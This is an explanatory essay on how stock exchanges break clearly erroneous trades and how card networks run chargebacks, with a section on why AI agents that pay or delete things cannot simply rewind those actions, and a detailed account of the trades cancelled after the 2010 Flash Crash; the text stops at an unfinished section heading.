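# Broken trades and chargebacks as ways to reverse what automated systems and AI agents do

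## What does it take to undo a completed transaction?

In a reversal, an institution undoes a completed transaction or moves its loss back to another party. Stock exchanges and card networks do this routinely. Exchanges break trades by declaring an executed trade void when its price is too far from the going price. Card networks run chargebacks, in which the buyer's bank forces the return of a card payment and charges it to the merchant's bank. Both let automated transactions run at full speed and correct some of the errors afterwards, which makes them an obvious model for AI agents, which buy things or change data on somebody's behalf.

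How much an institution can undo depends a good deal on how far the transaction has got. The most important point is finality, after which nobody can undo a transfer without the recipient's consent or a court order. Share trades and card payments become final at different stages, and neither is final when the customer's screen shows that the order has gone through.

### A share trade

An investor, or a program acting for one, tells a broker to buy a share. The broker accepts the order, which is the closest thing to an authorization in a share trade, and sends it to an exchange. The exchange matches it with an order to sell, and the trade is executed. The price is now fixed, but neither the share nor the money has moved.

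The securities and cash in a trade move at settlement, which the SEC, the US securities regulator, defines as the official transfer of the securities to the buyer's account and the cash to the seller's. Every trade therefore has both a trade date and a settlement date, as explained in *Understanding Settlement Cycles*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. Since May 2024, the standard gap between the two dates has been one business day, down from two.

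Clearing establishes who owes what to whom, and the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) does it for US shares. According to NSCC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026), the company receives trade data every day from more than 50 trading venues. Most trades arrive "locked in", meaning that the exchange has already matched buyer and seller, so NSCC only has to validate and record them. Its guarantee then takes effect. For trades in its main netting system, NSCC also steps between the two brokers, so it owes the share to the buyer's broker and the money to the seller's.

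NSCC then nets everything a broker has bought and sold in one company's shares for a given settlement date, together with deliveries left over from earlier days, into a single figure. A broker that bought 5,000 shares and sold 4,999 has one share to receive. Cancelling one of those trades means correcting the total, because there is no separate delivery to stop.

The share moves on the books of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a sister company of NSCC that holds securities as electronic entries. DTC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026) explains that a delivery from one DTC account to another transfers ownership. For the seller's broker, the delivery is final once the shares have moved from its DTC account to NSCC's. The seller's broker will then get its money even if the buyer's broker fails to pay, provided the seller's broker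 is not in default itself. For the buyer's broker, the delivery is final only at what NSCC calls the "effective time", broadly when NSCC has received that broker's payment or owes it money on balance. NSCC owns the shares until then. The cash moves at the end of the day through a Federal Reserve service whose payments are final immediately.

For roughly one business day, a bad trade is only a set of obligations, and that is when it is easiest to cancel.

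### A card payment

A card payment involves two banks: the issuer, which gave the buyer the card, and the acquirer, which takes card payments for the merchant. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages and money between them. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), written after a meeting between Mastercard managers and Federal Reserve analysts, explains how this works.

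The first step is authorization, in which the merchant sends a request through the acquirer and the network to the issuer. Automated checks confirm that the card is valid, the account is open and in good standing, and the buyer has enough credit or money. The issuer then sends back an approval or a decline. Mastercard put its average network response time at 130 milliseconds in 2012. An approval places a hold on the buyer's funds or credit line but moves no money. The merchant hands over the goods based on that approval.

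The merchant stores its approved sales and submits them in a batch, usually at least once a day. In clearing, the network sorts the batches by issuer and calculates what each bank owes. (Most PIN purchases in the US use a single message for both authorization and clearing.) In settlement, the network adds up each bank's debits and credits and moves a single net amount. The issuer then matches the cleared record to the hold, drops the hold and posts the charge to the buyer's account. The acquirer credits the merchant, usually within 24 hours of the merchant's submission. The U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works* describes the same two stages, authorization and then clearing and settlement, for card payments to federal agencies. Each day's payments reach the Treasury's account at the Federal Reserve before 2 p.m. the next day.

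At this point the banks have paid each other, and a share trade would be final. Here the buyer can still dispute the charge, within a time limit and for one of a list of permitted reasons. If the buyer wins, the network takes the amount out of the acquirer's net settlement and adds it to the issuer's. The chargeback is a new entry in a later settlement, and the original stays closed. The merchant's money is therefore safe from the buyer only once the time limit has passed. The arrangement depends on someone solvent being able to pay if the merchant can't, and Herbst-Murphy states that the acquirer pays if the merchant goes out of business.

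### Three remedies for one $100 error

People use "undo" to mean three things. An institution can declare the transaction void, somebody can send money back in a second transaction, or the transaction can stand and somebody can pay compensation for the loss.

Suppose a buyer's faulty program pays $120 for a share that trades at $20, an error of $100. The table covers the buyer, the seller and the buyer's broker, and leaves out fees.

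| | Buyer holds | Seller holds | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | $120 | one share | – |
| After the trade | one share | $120 | no change |
| Trade declared void | $120 | one share | no change |
| Seller sends $100 back | one share and $100 | $20 | no change |
| Broker compensates the buyer | one share and $100 | $120 | $100 poorer |

Only voiding the trade returns both sides to their original positions. The $100 refund restores the buyer's total to $120 at that day's price, but the buyer still owns a share that the program perhaps should never have bought. If the price drops to $15 the next morning, the buyer has $115 in share and cash instead of $120, and the seller has avoided a $5 loss. Compensation from the broker leaves the buyer in the same position as the refund, but lets the seller keep a $100 windfall at the broker's expense.

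A complete reverse trade, in which the seller buys the share back at $120, would also restore both holdings. But the seller would have to agree to it and would lose $100 by doing so, which is why a power to void trades is useful. Voiding a trade doesn't undo anything either party did afterward. A buyer who had already sold the share to a third person for $20 would get the $120 back but then owe the seller a share.

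Card payments have a close equivalent of each remedy. If the merchant cancels before clearing, the issuer releases the hold. This is closest to voiding, because no money has moved. In a refund, the merchant willingly sends the money back in a second transaction. A chargeback also returns the money later, but without the merchant's consent, and it does not by itself return the goods. If a bank covers a disputed $100 from its own funds and lets the merchant keep the payment, it is compensating the customer.

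The available remedy depends partly on timing. NSCC also runs services that it does not guarantee, including some for mutual funds and insurance products. If one participant in these services fails to pay, NSCC may reverse the credit it has given to the other side, and it has built its systems to do so before that day's settlement is complete. If it doesn't reverse the credit in time, it may debit the other side on the next settlement day. The other side loses the same sum either way, but after settlement NSCC has to collect money that has already been paid out rather than remove a provisional entry.

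### Why an AI agent cannot simply rewind

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person or company. The agents discussed here run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. The model selects a step, and the surrounding software sends it as a "tool call" to an outside service such as a bank, a shop or a database. Agents already transfer money, rent computing capacity and delete customer records this way (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *ACRFence*).

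Developers of agents have borrowed the idea of undo from other software. Many agent frameworks save the agent's state at intervals as a checkpoint. When something goes wrong, the operator or the framework restores the checkpoint and the agent tries again. But the checkpoint covers only the agent's side, so restoring it does not change the ledger on the bank's computers.

Restoring an agent's earlier state can even make matters worse. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent sends Bob $500 and then crashes at a later step. The framework restores the state from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and pays again. Banks and payment companies normally guard against this by having each request carry a unique reference and ignoring a second request with the same one. This works for ordinary programs, which repeat a request exactly. But an LLM writes the request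 anew and may attach a new reference, in which case the bank processes it as a separate payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

In a small test with a simulated bank, all ten restored runs produced a duplicate action, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test establishes that restoring caused the duplicates, but one set-up cannot establish how often this happens in real use. The problem is not confined to one product. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks, found reports of trouble with repeated or leftover outside effects in every one, and found none that guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. Google warns developers in the documentation for its own framework that rewinding does not undo external effects.

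*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews newer recovery mechanisms, several of which log the effects an agent has already had on outside services. Such a log can prevent a duplicate payment but cannot recover the original, and the paper finds no mechanism that spares the user from having to sort out these effects with the outside service. An agent's owner who wants a mistaken payment back therefore has to ask the merchant or the bank, like any other payer.

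### How common rollback is in research on agents

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much attention researchers give to this. Their survey, *Always-On Agents*, covers persistent agents. An ordinary agent resets after each task, but a persistent or "always-on" agent acts on information kept from earlier sessions, such as a user's preferences, unfinished tasks and permissions. An old error can therefore lead to a new action months later.

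They separate three kinds of rollback. Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored, say a wrong delivery address. Workflow rollback unwinds a task that has stopped halfway, as when an agent has reserved a flight, finds no hotel and cancels the flight. External-effect rollback undoes an effect already committed in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Effects of this last kind often have no literal undo, because the agent does not own the thing it has changed. What remains is what computer scientists call compensation, a counter-action that makes up for the first. (The word is a trap. In the terms of the $100 example, a counter-action is usually a second transaction, and not a payment for a loss that stands.)

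Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 (about 6 percent) expose a rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Ding and colleagues started from 97 works, followed citations in both directions, and then ran fifteen rounds of searches in four databases of research papers, covering January 2023 to June 2026 plus some older classics. They labelled each work by which of ten stages of an agent's information handling it addresses, one of which is rollback. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels.

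The exact number deserves little weight. In that double-checked sample, the two coders between them marked 19 works as dealing with rollback but agreed on only 11. Ding and colleagues call the 27 an estimate with a margin of several works. The scarcity is harder to doubt, because many of the search rounds deliberately looked for rollback and related subjects, which should have raised the number.

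The 435 works include surveys, benchmarks and even classic psychology papers on human memory, which would not be expected to contain a rollback mechanism, so 6 percent may understate the share of agent systems that can roll back. But the 27 combine all three kinds of rollback. Ding and colleagues say that external-effect rollback, the kind needed to undo a mistaken payment, is rarer than the total suggests, but they give no separate number for it. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information has been corrupted, or what resources it requires.

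The count also covers research papers, not products in use, and only what builders put into the agent. It would not include a bank's power to charge back a payment or an exchange's power to void a trade.

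## How does a market decide that a trade is clearly erroneous?

US stock markets decide whether a trade is clearly erroneous mostly by how far its price is from a reference price, usually the last sale before it. An officer voids the trade if the gap reaches a set percentage. Nobody has to prove that a trader mistyped an order or that a program malfunctioned. Since October 2022, officers have applied this test mainly to trades outside regular trading hours, because price bands prevent most badly priced trades during those hours.

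This section follows FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* (Rule 11892), which covers trades in exchange-listed shares that brokers make away from the exchanges and report to FINRA. The exchanges have closely matching rules for trades on their own systems. The Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE) sets out one of these in its notice *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026).

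FINRA tries to reach the same result as the exchanges. If an exchange has broken trades at about the same price and time, FINRA generally breaks the matching off-exchange trades too. But if several exchanges have related trades and any of them has let its trades stand, FINRA generally lets the off-exchange trades stand.

### Who reviews a trade, and how quickly

At FINRA, an executive vice president in one of two departments, or an officer whom that person designates, reviews trades on his or her own initiative. When FINRA introduced the present rules in 2010, in *Regulatory Notice 10-04*, brokers could not ask for a review, and today they can do so only after certain technical faults. Exchanges are more open to requests, since the Texas exchange's rule refers to the trade "that is the subject of the complaint".

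The officer should generally act within 30 minutes of becoming aware of the trade. In extraordinary circumstances, the officer has until the start of trading on the day after the trade, which is normally still before settlement.

FINRA notifies each party as soon as practicable after voiding a trade, and a party can usually appeal to a committee. Under the 2010 procedure, the appeal had to reach FINRA in writing within 30 minutes of the notification, and the committee generally ruled on the same trading day. Parties could appeal only a decision to break a trade, so if the officer let the trade stand, the side that had lost money on the price had no further remedy under these rules.

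### The percentage test

The reference price is normally the "consolidated last sale", the most recent sale reported from any US market before the trade under review. The table shows how far a trade's price must be from the reference price for the trade to be clearly erroneous. Normal hours are 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern Time, and the percentages in the normal-hours column now apply only to the few securities that have no price bands.

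| Reference price or event | Normal hours | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a share last sold for $40 and somebody sells it at 6 p.m. for $35.90. The officer can break a trade if its gap from the reference price equals or exceeds the guideline, which here is 10 percent, or $4. That covers any sale at $36 or less. The $35.90 sale is 10.25 percent below the $40 reference price, so the officer can break it. A sale at $36.10 would stand because the gap is only 9.75 percent. The same test applies to purchases above the reference price, so the officer can break one at $44 or more.

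Because the guidelines in the table change in steps, a one-cent difference in the last sale price can decide whether a trade stands. If the last sale was at $25.00, an evening sale at $21 stands, because it is 16 percent lower and the guideline is 20 percent. If the last sale was at $25.01, the guideline falls to 10 percent and the same sale can be broken. Any fixed schedule has oddities like this, but it also lets traders work out in advance roughly which trades can be broken.

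The officer keeps some discretion over trades in a single share, so the outcome can't be predicted exactly. The officer may consider whether news had come out, whether trading had just resumed after a halt, whether a system had failed, and how the share had been trading before. The officer may also choose a different reference price, such as when the last sale came before important news or the share had hardly traded for a long time. A sale at $35.90 might therefore stand if the company had just announced a large loss.

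FINRA's general definition of "clearly erroneous" covers an obvious error in any term of a trade, including the number of shares or the identity of the security, but the percentage thresholds in the table measure only price. If a program buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 at the going price, it has made an obvious error, but the trade doesn't meet any of the thresholds. FINRA also stated in the 2010 notice that its power to break trades does not extend to fraudulent trading by someone who has broken into a customer's account.

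So the test protects the market's prices more than it protects the person who made the mistake. This lets an officer apply it in half an hour without learning what anybody intended, but it also makes the test poorly suited to mistaken purchases made at normal prices.

### Errors in many shares at once

A fault at a large trading firm, or a general panic, can affect dozens of stocks within minutes. If 20 or more securities are involved, FINRA and the exchanges may treat the trades as one event. They agree on the period to review and on one or more moments before the trouble started from which to take reference prices. FINRA then voids every trade in the period that is 30 percent or more away from its reference price. For these events, and for those involving 5 to 19 securities, the officer cannot consider the additional factors that apply to a single stock.

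The threshold makes a large difference to individual traders. If the reference price is $40, an evening sale at $30 is 25 percent below it. That sale can be broken if it is an isolated error, but it stands if it happens during an event involving 20 different stocks.

FINRA has not explained why the threshold is 30 percent. The closest Rule 11892 comes to a reason is its statement that an event may affect so many trades that "immediate finality is necessary" to keep the market fair and orderly. A high threshold serves that aim because it leaves most trades in place. Breaking a trade can leave a buyer who has already resold the shares or hedged the purchase with an unexpected position. A fall in many shares together is also more likely to reflect real selling than a fall in one share, which may be another reason to break fewer trades. Both explanations are inferences from how the rule works.

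Nobody can appeal a ruling that FINRA makes jointly with one or more other markets. FINRA gives no reason for this, but the rule is probably meant to keep outcomes consistent across markets. If FINRA's committee reversed its part of a joint ruling, off-exchange trades would stand even though exchanges had voided trades made at the same price and time. FINRA has to coordinate with the other markets on events involving 20 or more securities, so rulings on the largest events will usually be final.

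### Why most daytime trades now stand

The 2022 change grew out of the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, a severe disruption in the US share market that led to two reforms. One was a set of amendments, initially adopted as a trial, that gave officers less discretion to depart from fixed percentages when they broke trades. The other was the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which introduced price bands in 2013.

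During normal hours, a computer averages a share's trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band that extends a certain percentage above and below that average. Trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share has to pause trading in it. The pause gives traders time to reconsider and submit new orders, and an auction normally sets the price at which trading restarts.

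For nine years the bands and the percentage test both applied, so an officer could break a trade that the bands had allowed. For example, a share with a reference price of $60 might have bands 10 percent either side, at $54 and $66. A sale at $57 was inside the bands, so the system let it through. But it was 5 percent below the reference price, and the guideline for a share above $50 was 3 percent, so an officer could break it afterwards.

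Some commenters had asked the markets to fix this before the bands started, and an advisory subcommittee recommended the same in 2016. The markets waited until the SEC had made the bands permanent, in 2019, and until they had narrowed the double-width bands used at the open and, for some shares, at the close. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2022), FINRA supported the change by arguing that the bands could be considered better protection than cancellation because they prevent the bad trade, and that traders needed to know that a trade inside the bands would stand. FINRA relied on its experience with the two systems and didn't count the trades that officers had broken inside the bands, so the notice doesn't show how much protection investors gave up.

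Since October 1, 2022, an officer can review a trade made in normal hours only in these cases:

- The security is not covered by the price-band plan. Rights and warrants are excluded from it, and opening auctions are ordinarily exempt. The percentages in the table apply.
- The bands were unavailable when the trade took place, for example because of a failure in the system that publishes them.
- A broker's technical fault led to a trade outside the bands. The broker can ask for a review, but has to certify that the fault was genuine. The Texas exchange's version covers a fault in the exchange's own systems instead.
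- The trade happened after the listing exchange had halted or paused trading in the share. If a communications failure let the trade through, FINRA voids it whatever the price.
- The reference price behind the bands was itself wrong, either after a corporate action or new listing, or after a pause that ended without an auction.

The last case shows how an automatic limit can fail when its reference price is wrong. In one of FINRA's examples, a company replaces every ten old shares with one new share. The old share closed at $5, so the new one should be worth about $50. But it opens at $5, and the computer sets bands at $4.50 and $5.50. The bands work as designed, but every trade inside them is at about a tenth of the right price. An officer can substitute $50 as the reference price and break the trades.

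In another example, a share trades at $20 until a large buy order pushes it to the upper band at $22 and triggers a pause. The buyer then cancels the order. When trading resumes, only two old quotes are left, an offer to buy at $10 and an offer to sell at $90. The computer takes the midpoint, $50, and sets bands at $45 and $55. The officer would use $22 instead of $50. FINRA argued that without this exception it would have no authority to review the trades, because they took place inside the bands.

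The exception for a technical fault is narrow. Only a brokerage firm that belongs to FINRA can certify the fault, and the trade must have ended up outside the bands, so the exception doesn't help an investor whose own program pays too much inside them. One passage of the rule bars appeals in these cases and another allows them. FINRA wrote in the 2022 notice that it was adding a bar, which suggests that the passage allowing them is left over from an earlier version.

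FINRA has a separate power meant for mistakes that last several days. If people trade a share based on the same fundamentally wrong information about its issuance, FINRA can void the whole series of trades without applying any percentage threshold, but it can't void trades that have reached their settlement date. Faster settlement has greatly narrowed this power since FINRA adopted it in 2014. A trade made on Monday now settles on Tuesday, so an officer who discovers the mistake on Tuesday evening can void only Tuesday's trades.

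### Changing the price instead of voiding the trade

A FINRA officer can now only void a trade or leave it as it is. Until February 2010, an officer could also correct a bad price by modifying the trade's terms. FINRA removed that power in the 2010 rules, as part of a joint effort with the exchanges to make outcomes more transparent and final.

Suppose a rule let officers move the price of an erroneous trade to the edge of the guideline. A seller's program sells a $40 share for $20 in the evening, and the officers raise the price to the edge, $36. The buyer would keep the share and pay another $16. If the buyer had already resold the share for $38, they would still make $2. If the trade were voided instead, the buyer would have to buy a replacement share, probably at about $40, and would lose about $2. Adjustment is easier on everyone who traded the share afterward because the share stays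 where it is.

Adjustment would also reduce the difference in outcome between trades just inside and just outside the percentage threshold. Under the present rule, a seller who sells at $35.90 gets the share back and loses nothing, while one who sells at $36.10 receives $3.90 less than the reference price. A 20-cent difference decides who bears a loss of about $4. With adjustment, the first seller would receive $36, and both would lose almost the same amount.

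Adjusting the price can hold people to terms they never agreed to. The buyer may have set a limit of $20 and may not want the share at $36, or have the money for it. A seller who never meant to sell still loses the share. Voiding the trade imposes no new terms on either side, which is a good reason to prefer it when the trade itself was a mistake. If the seller did want to sell and only the price was wrong, adjustment comes closer to what both sides intended.

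### Trading through the night

The 2022 change left review in place outside normal hours because there were no bands during those hours. Five US exchanges now have conditional SEC approval to extend those hours by trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern Time, scheduled to start on December 6, 2026, according to *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026). Private trading venues already operate at night, but with fewer traders and wider gaps between buying and selling prices, so a careless order can more easily execute at a bad price.

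Rule 11892 has no separate provision for overnight trades, so its evening percentages also apply to off-exchange trades at 2 a.m. The latest amendment it lists is from October 2022. For trades on its own exchange, Nasdaq told the SEC that it would rely on its existing clearly erroneous rules in the new session, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment Nos. 2 and 3* (2026).

The markets have added temporary price bands for the night session, which the SEC approved in August 2026 (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). For each share, the listing exchange takes the official close and the last sale of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of these prices, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. Unlike the daytime bands, these stay fixed all night, and hitting one does not trigger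 a pause. The listing exchange can halt trading in a share if it judges this necessary, but the share then can't trade again until the night session ends.

With these bands, each part of the trading day has a different mix of prevention and repair:

| Eastern Time | Price bands | Review by percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | none | yes |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | moving | only in the listed exceptions |
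| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | none | yes |
| 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | fixed | yes |

The overlap that FINRA removed from daytime trading in 2022 reappears at night. If both prices for a share are $40, the bands are at $32 and $48, so a trading venue may execute a sale at $34. But that sale is 15 percent below a $40 reference price, which exceeds the 10 percent guideline, so an officer may break it the same night.

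The gap is much larger for cheap shares, because the bands have a minimum width. For a share that closes at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from its reference price. A share with a $5 reference price can therefore trade anywhere between $2 and $8. A sale at $3 is allowed even though it is 40 percent below the reference price, twice the 20 percent guideline. For shares like this, cancellation and the trader's own limit price remain the main protections at night. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) explains that both Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will generally execute only limit orders in the night session, which set the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept.

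The markets expect the bands to affect trading only rarely. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), a letter to the SEC on behalf of all the markets, reports on trades at Blue Ocean, a private venue that already operates overnight. On an average day, the bands would have affected no S&P 500 stocks, 0.6 exchange-traded products and 0.4 other stocks, in total less than 0.1 percent of volume.

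But Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than about 20 percent from an evening price, so the most extreme orders never became trades and are missing from the data. Nasdaq tried to allow for this by counting trades at 18 percent, assuming that orders beyond the limit would come with a cluster of trades just short of it. That is plausible when a share's price is moving, but less so when a program sends a single absurd price. The figures also omit trades between the percentage guideline and the band, which is the range that matters most for cancellation.

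FINRA has made review at night easier in one respect, by requiring faster reports of off-exchange trades. Brokers generally had until 4:15 a.m. to report those made overnight, so FINRA might not learn of a 9:05 p.m. trade for seven hours. FINRA (2026) set a new deadline of 10 seconds, starting with the longer hours. The 30-minute aim runs from when the officer becomes aware of the trade, so faster reports should bring faster decisions.

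The reference price for overnight trades is less settled. These trades are "not last-sale eligible", according to Mondaq's *NYSE And Nasdaq Move To 23-Hour Trading Day* (2026). If FINRA also excludes them from the "consolidated last sale", an officer who reviews a trade at 3 a.m. would start from a price set the evening before, even if the share price had moved a long way since. The officer could choose another reference price because of news or thin trading. That would probably be fairer, but it would bring back the discretion that the reforms after the Flash Crash were meant to reduce.

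The outer deadline also fits poorly with trading that continues through midnight. An officer has until "the start of trading" on the day after the trade, and it is unclear when that is if trading doesn't stop overnight. FINRA's new reporting rules start Tuesday's trade date at 8 p.m. on Monday, but FINRA limited that definition to reporting.

The markets plan to replace the fixed overnight bands by the end of 2027 with bands that move during the session, possibly at lower percentages. FINRA argued in 2022 for letting trades inside the daytime bands stand, and that argument would also apply at night once the overnight bands resemble the daytime ones.

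## Which trades were cancelled after the 2010 Flash Crash, and why those?

On May 6, 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, the exchanges' rules still let officials choose the threshold for cancelling trades, and they chose it after the market had closed. They cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60 percent or more away from the share's last price at 2:40. Trades closer to that price stood, even sales at half of it. Traders could not know the threshold during the crash, and some firms said afterwards that the risk of broken trades had been a factor in deciding whether to keep trading.

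### Twenty minutes in May

Share prices had been slipping since the morning, partly over fears about Greek government debt. Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, outlined the rest for Congress five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 3.9 percent from the previous day's close. By 2:47 it was down more than 9 percent. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day down 3.2 percent.

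The fall in shares closely followed a fall in E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Regulators eventually blamed the crash on one large sale of these contracts during an already bad day, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Most shares fell about as far as the indexes did. On May 18, the staff of the SEC and of the CFTC, which regulates futures, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They found that 86 percent of US-listed securities never traded as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price. The other 14 percent fell further, and some fell to a penny.

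### How a $40 share sells for a penny

Many investors sell with a market order, which tells the broker to take the best price available and sets no minimum. The exchange matches the order with the highest bid, then the next highest, and so on until all the shares are sold. A stop-loss order can turn into a market order automatically when the share drops to a price the investor chose in advance.

Market makers, the firms that quote prices to both buyers and sellers, were sometimes obliged to show a price when they didn't want to trade. They met the obligation with stub quotes, which were nominal bids or offers, such as a bid of one cent. A stub quote was often the lowest bid on the list, and in normal trading there were plenty of better bids above it. On May 6 many of the better bids disappeared within seconds, and market orders to sell used up the rest and reached the stub quotes.

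The consulting company Accenture is the best-known case. The best bid for its shares fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, and some shares traded at a penny in the same second as others traded above $30. Schapiro said automated systems "follow their coded logic regardless of outcome", and she thought a person would probably have stopped such orders.

Buyers also traded against stub offers, which stood far above the market. In 1,205 trades, they paid more than 90 percent above the 2:40 price, spending $457 million on 268,000 shares, or about $1,700 a share. Sellers sold 3.6 million shares at more than 90 percent below the 2:40 price, for an average of 16 cents a share.

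Many of those who sold at a penny didn't own the shares. They were selling short, which means delivering borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less. According to the CFTC and SEC staff, short sales made up 70 percent of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and 90 percent in the next five minutes. Someone who sells short at a penny can gain at most a penny a share, so these sales were probably automatic, which supports calling them errors.

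### Where the exchanges drew the line

The officials' rule had three parts: a window, a reference price and a threshold.

The window ran from 2:40 to 3:00 p.m. and had to be long enough to include late trades at extreme prices. A large Vanguard fund dropped to 15 cents at 2:55, when the market's recovery was well under way, and another fund traded for a fraction of a cent at 2:58.

The reference price was that of the last trade at or before 2:40, and it stayed the same for the whole window. The usual reference, the last sale before the suspect trade, would not have worked, because once one Accenture share had sold for a penny, the next penny sale would have matched the reference price.

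The threshold was 60 percent above or below the last price. For a share that had last traded at $40, the limits were $16 and $64. The exchanges therefore broke a sale at $15.90, and the seller got the share back. A sale at $16.10, only 20 cents higher, stood, so that seller lost almost $24 compared with the price a few minutes earlier.

The staff's count of trades in the window, sorted by distance from the 2:40 price, gives an idea of how many fell on each side:

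| Distance from 2:40 price | Trades below it | Trades above it | Under the 60% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 4,912,125 | 2,108,076 | stood |
| 10% to 30% | 76,813 | 11,002 | stood |
| 30% to 60% | 10,313 | 668 | stood |
| 60% to 90% | 2,963 | 429 | broken |
| Over 90% | 11,510 | 1,205 | broken |

About four in five of the trades beyond the 60 percent threshold were more than 90 percent away from the 2:40 price. Comparatively few were near 60 percent, so a threshold of 50 or 70 percent would have changed the total by only about a tenth. In effect, the exchanges cancelled the trades against stub quotes and a few thousand others. Today's 30 percent threshold for large events would have added almost 11,000 trades, increasing the total by about two-thirds.

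The rule left many trades at bad prices in place. A sale of Procter & Gamble shares at $39.37 stood, even though it was 36 percent below the 2:40 price. That was the deepest fall of any company in the Dow, so the exchanges broke no low-priced sales of Dow stocks. Based on the dollar totals in the staff's data, sellers across the market whose trades were 10 to 60 percent below the 2:40 price received between $107 million and $210 million less than they would have at that price. Part of this was an ordinary market loss, since the indexes themselves fell more than 5 percent in the same minutes. But some of these sellers had sold into the same empty order books as the sellers whose trades were cancelled.

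### Counting the broken trades

The total was nearly 21,000 cancelled trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, or about three in every thousand trades in the window. The last two rows of the table add up to only about 16,000. The staff left out trades with an incorrect time stamp, which may explain some of the difference.

The reported number of securities also depends on the date of the source. Schapiro told Congress on May 11 that the exchanges had cancelled trades in 286 securities. A week later, the preliminary report listed 227 exchange-traded funds with broken trades and said such funds made up nearly 70 percent of the securities affected, which implies a total of about 325. The higher count is probably more complete, since PLANSPONSOR describes the cancellations as taking place over the weeks after the crash.

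### Why so many were funds

An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, owns a basket of shares or bonds, and its own shares trade on an exchange all day. The CFTC and SEC staff looked at 838 ETFs and found that 27 percent had broken trades.

Schapiro had pointed out that many of the securities with cancelled trades were thinly traded, and in a thin market one large order can exhaust the bids. But thin trading can't fully explain which ETFs had broken trades, because only 16 percent of the smallest quarter by assets had them, compared with 31 percent of the larger funds. A fund's holdings seem to have mattered more. Bond funds were mostly unaffected, and PIMCO, which specializes in bonds, had no broken trades in any of its ten ETFs.

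The staff offered several possible reasons and had not settled on one. Market makers in an ETF usually protect themselves by trading the shares it holds or something similar, and they may have been unable to do so while those prices were so volatile. Private investors may also have placed many stop-loss orders on ETFs. Another possible reason is that orders on two exchanges could not reach the bids on NYSE Arca, the main exchange for nearly all ETFs. Shortly before the steep fall, those two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca under a rule that lets them bypass a market that responds too slowly.

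It was unusually easy to tell when a fund's price was wrong, because anyone can add up the value of its holdings. A share in a fund of large US companies could not have been worth only a cent when those companies' own shares had fallen by less than a tenth. The companies that ran the ETFs told the SEC that they had noticed nothing out of the ordinary inside the funds, and at 4 p.m. they calculated each fund's value as on any other day.

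### When only one of two linked trades is cancelled

Suppose a trading firm bought the $40 share at $15.90 because the price seemed absurdly low, then resold it a few minutes later at $30 for a profit of $14.10. After the close, the exchanges cancelled the purchase because its price was just over 60 percent below the reference price. The resale stood because its price was only 25 percent below. The firm now owed a share it didn't have and had to buy one at the recovered price of $39, which was $9 more than it had received from the resale.

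The table gives each party's gain or loss, with the share valued at $39.

| | Both trades stand | First trade cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Original seller | –$23.10 | $0 |
| Trading firm | +$14.10 | –$9.00 |
| Buyer at $30 | +$9.00 | +$9.00 |

When the trade was cancelled, the firm had to cover the original seller's full $23.10 loss, although it had gained only $14.10 of that amount. The other $9 had gone to the buyer who paid $30, and that buyer kept it.

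A firm could also end up with a share it didn't want. If it bought the share at $45 and sold it at $70, the exchanges cancelled the sale but let the purchase stand, which left the firm holding a share worth $39.

Cancelling the resale as well would have spared the firm a loss, but the second buyer had paid a price within the limits and might have resold the share too. Moving the first trade's price to the edge of the threshold would have transferred just 10 cents from the firm to the seller, but FINRA had given up that remedy only three months earlier.

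Traders often balance a position in shares with one in options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Different authorities could decide whether to cancel each half. The stock exchanges agreed on their rule on Thursday evening, but several options exchanges did not decide until Friday to cancel some of Thursday's trades. In the meantime, a firm with positions in both markets could not be sure what it owned.

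### Did the fear of cancellation keep buyers away?

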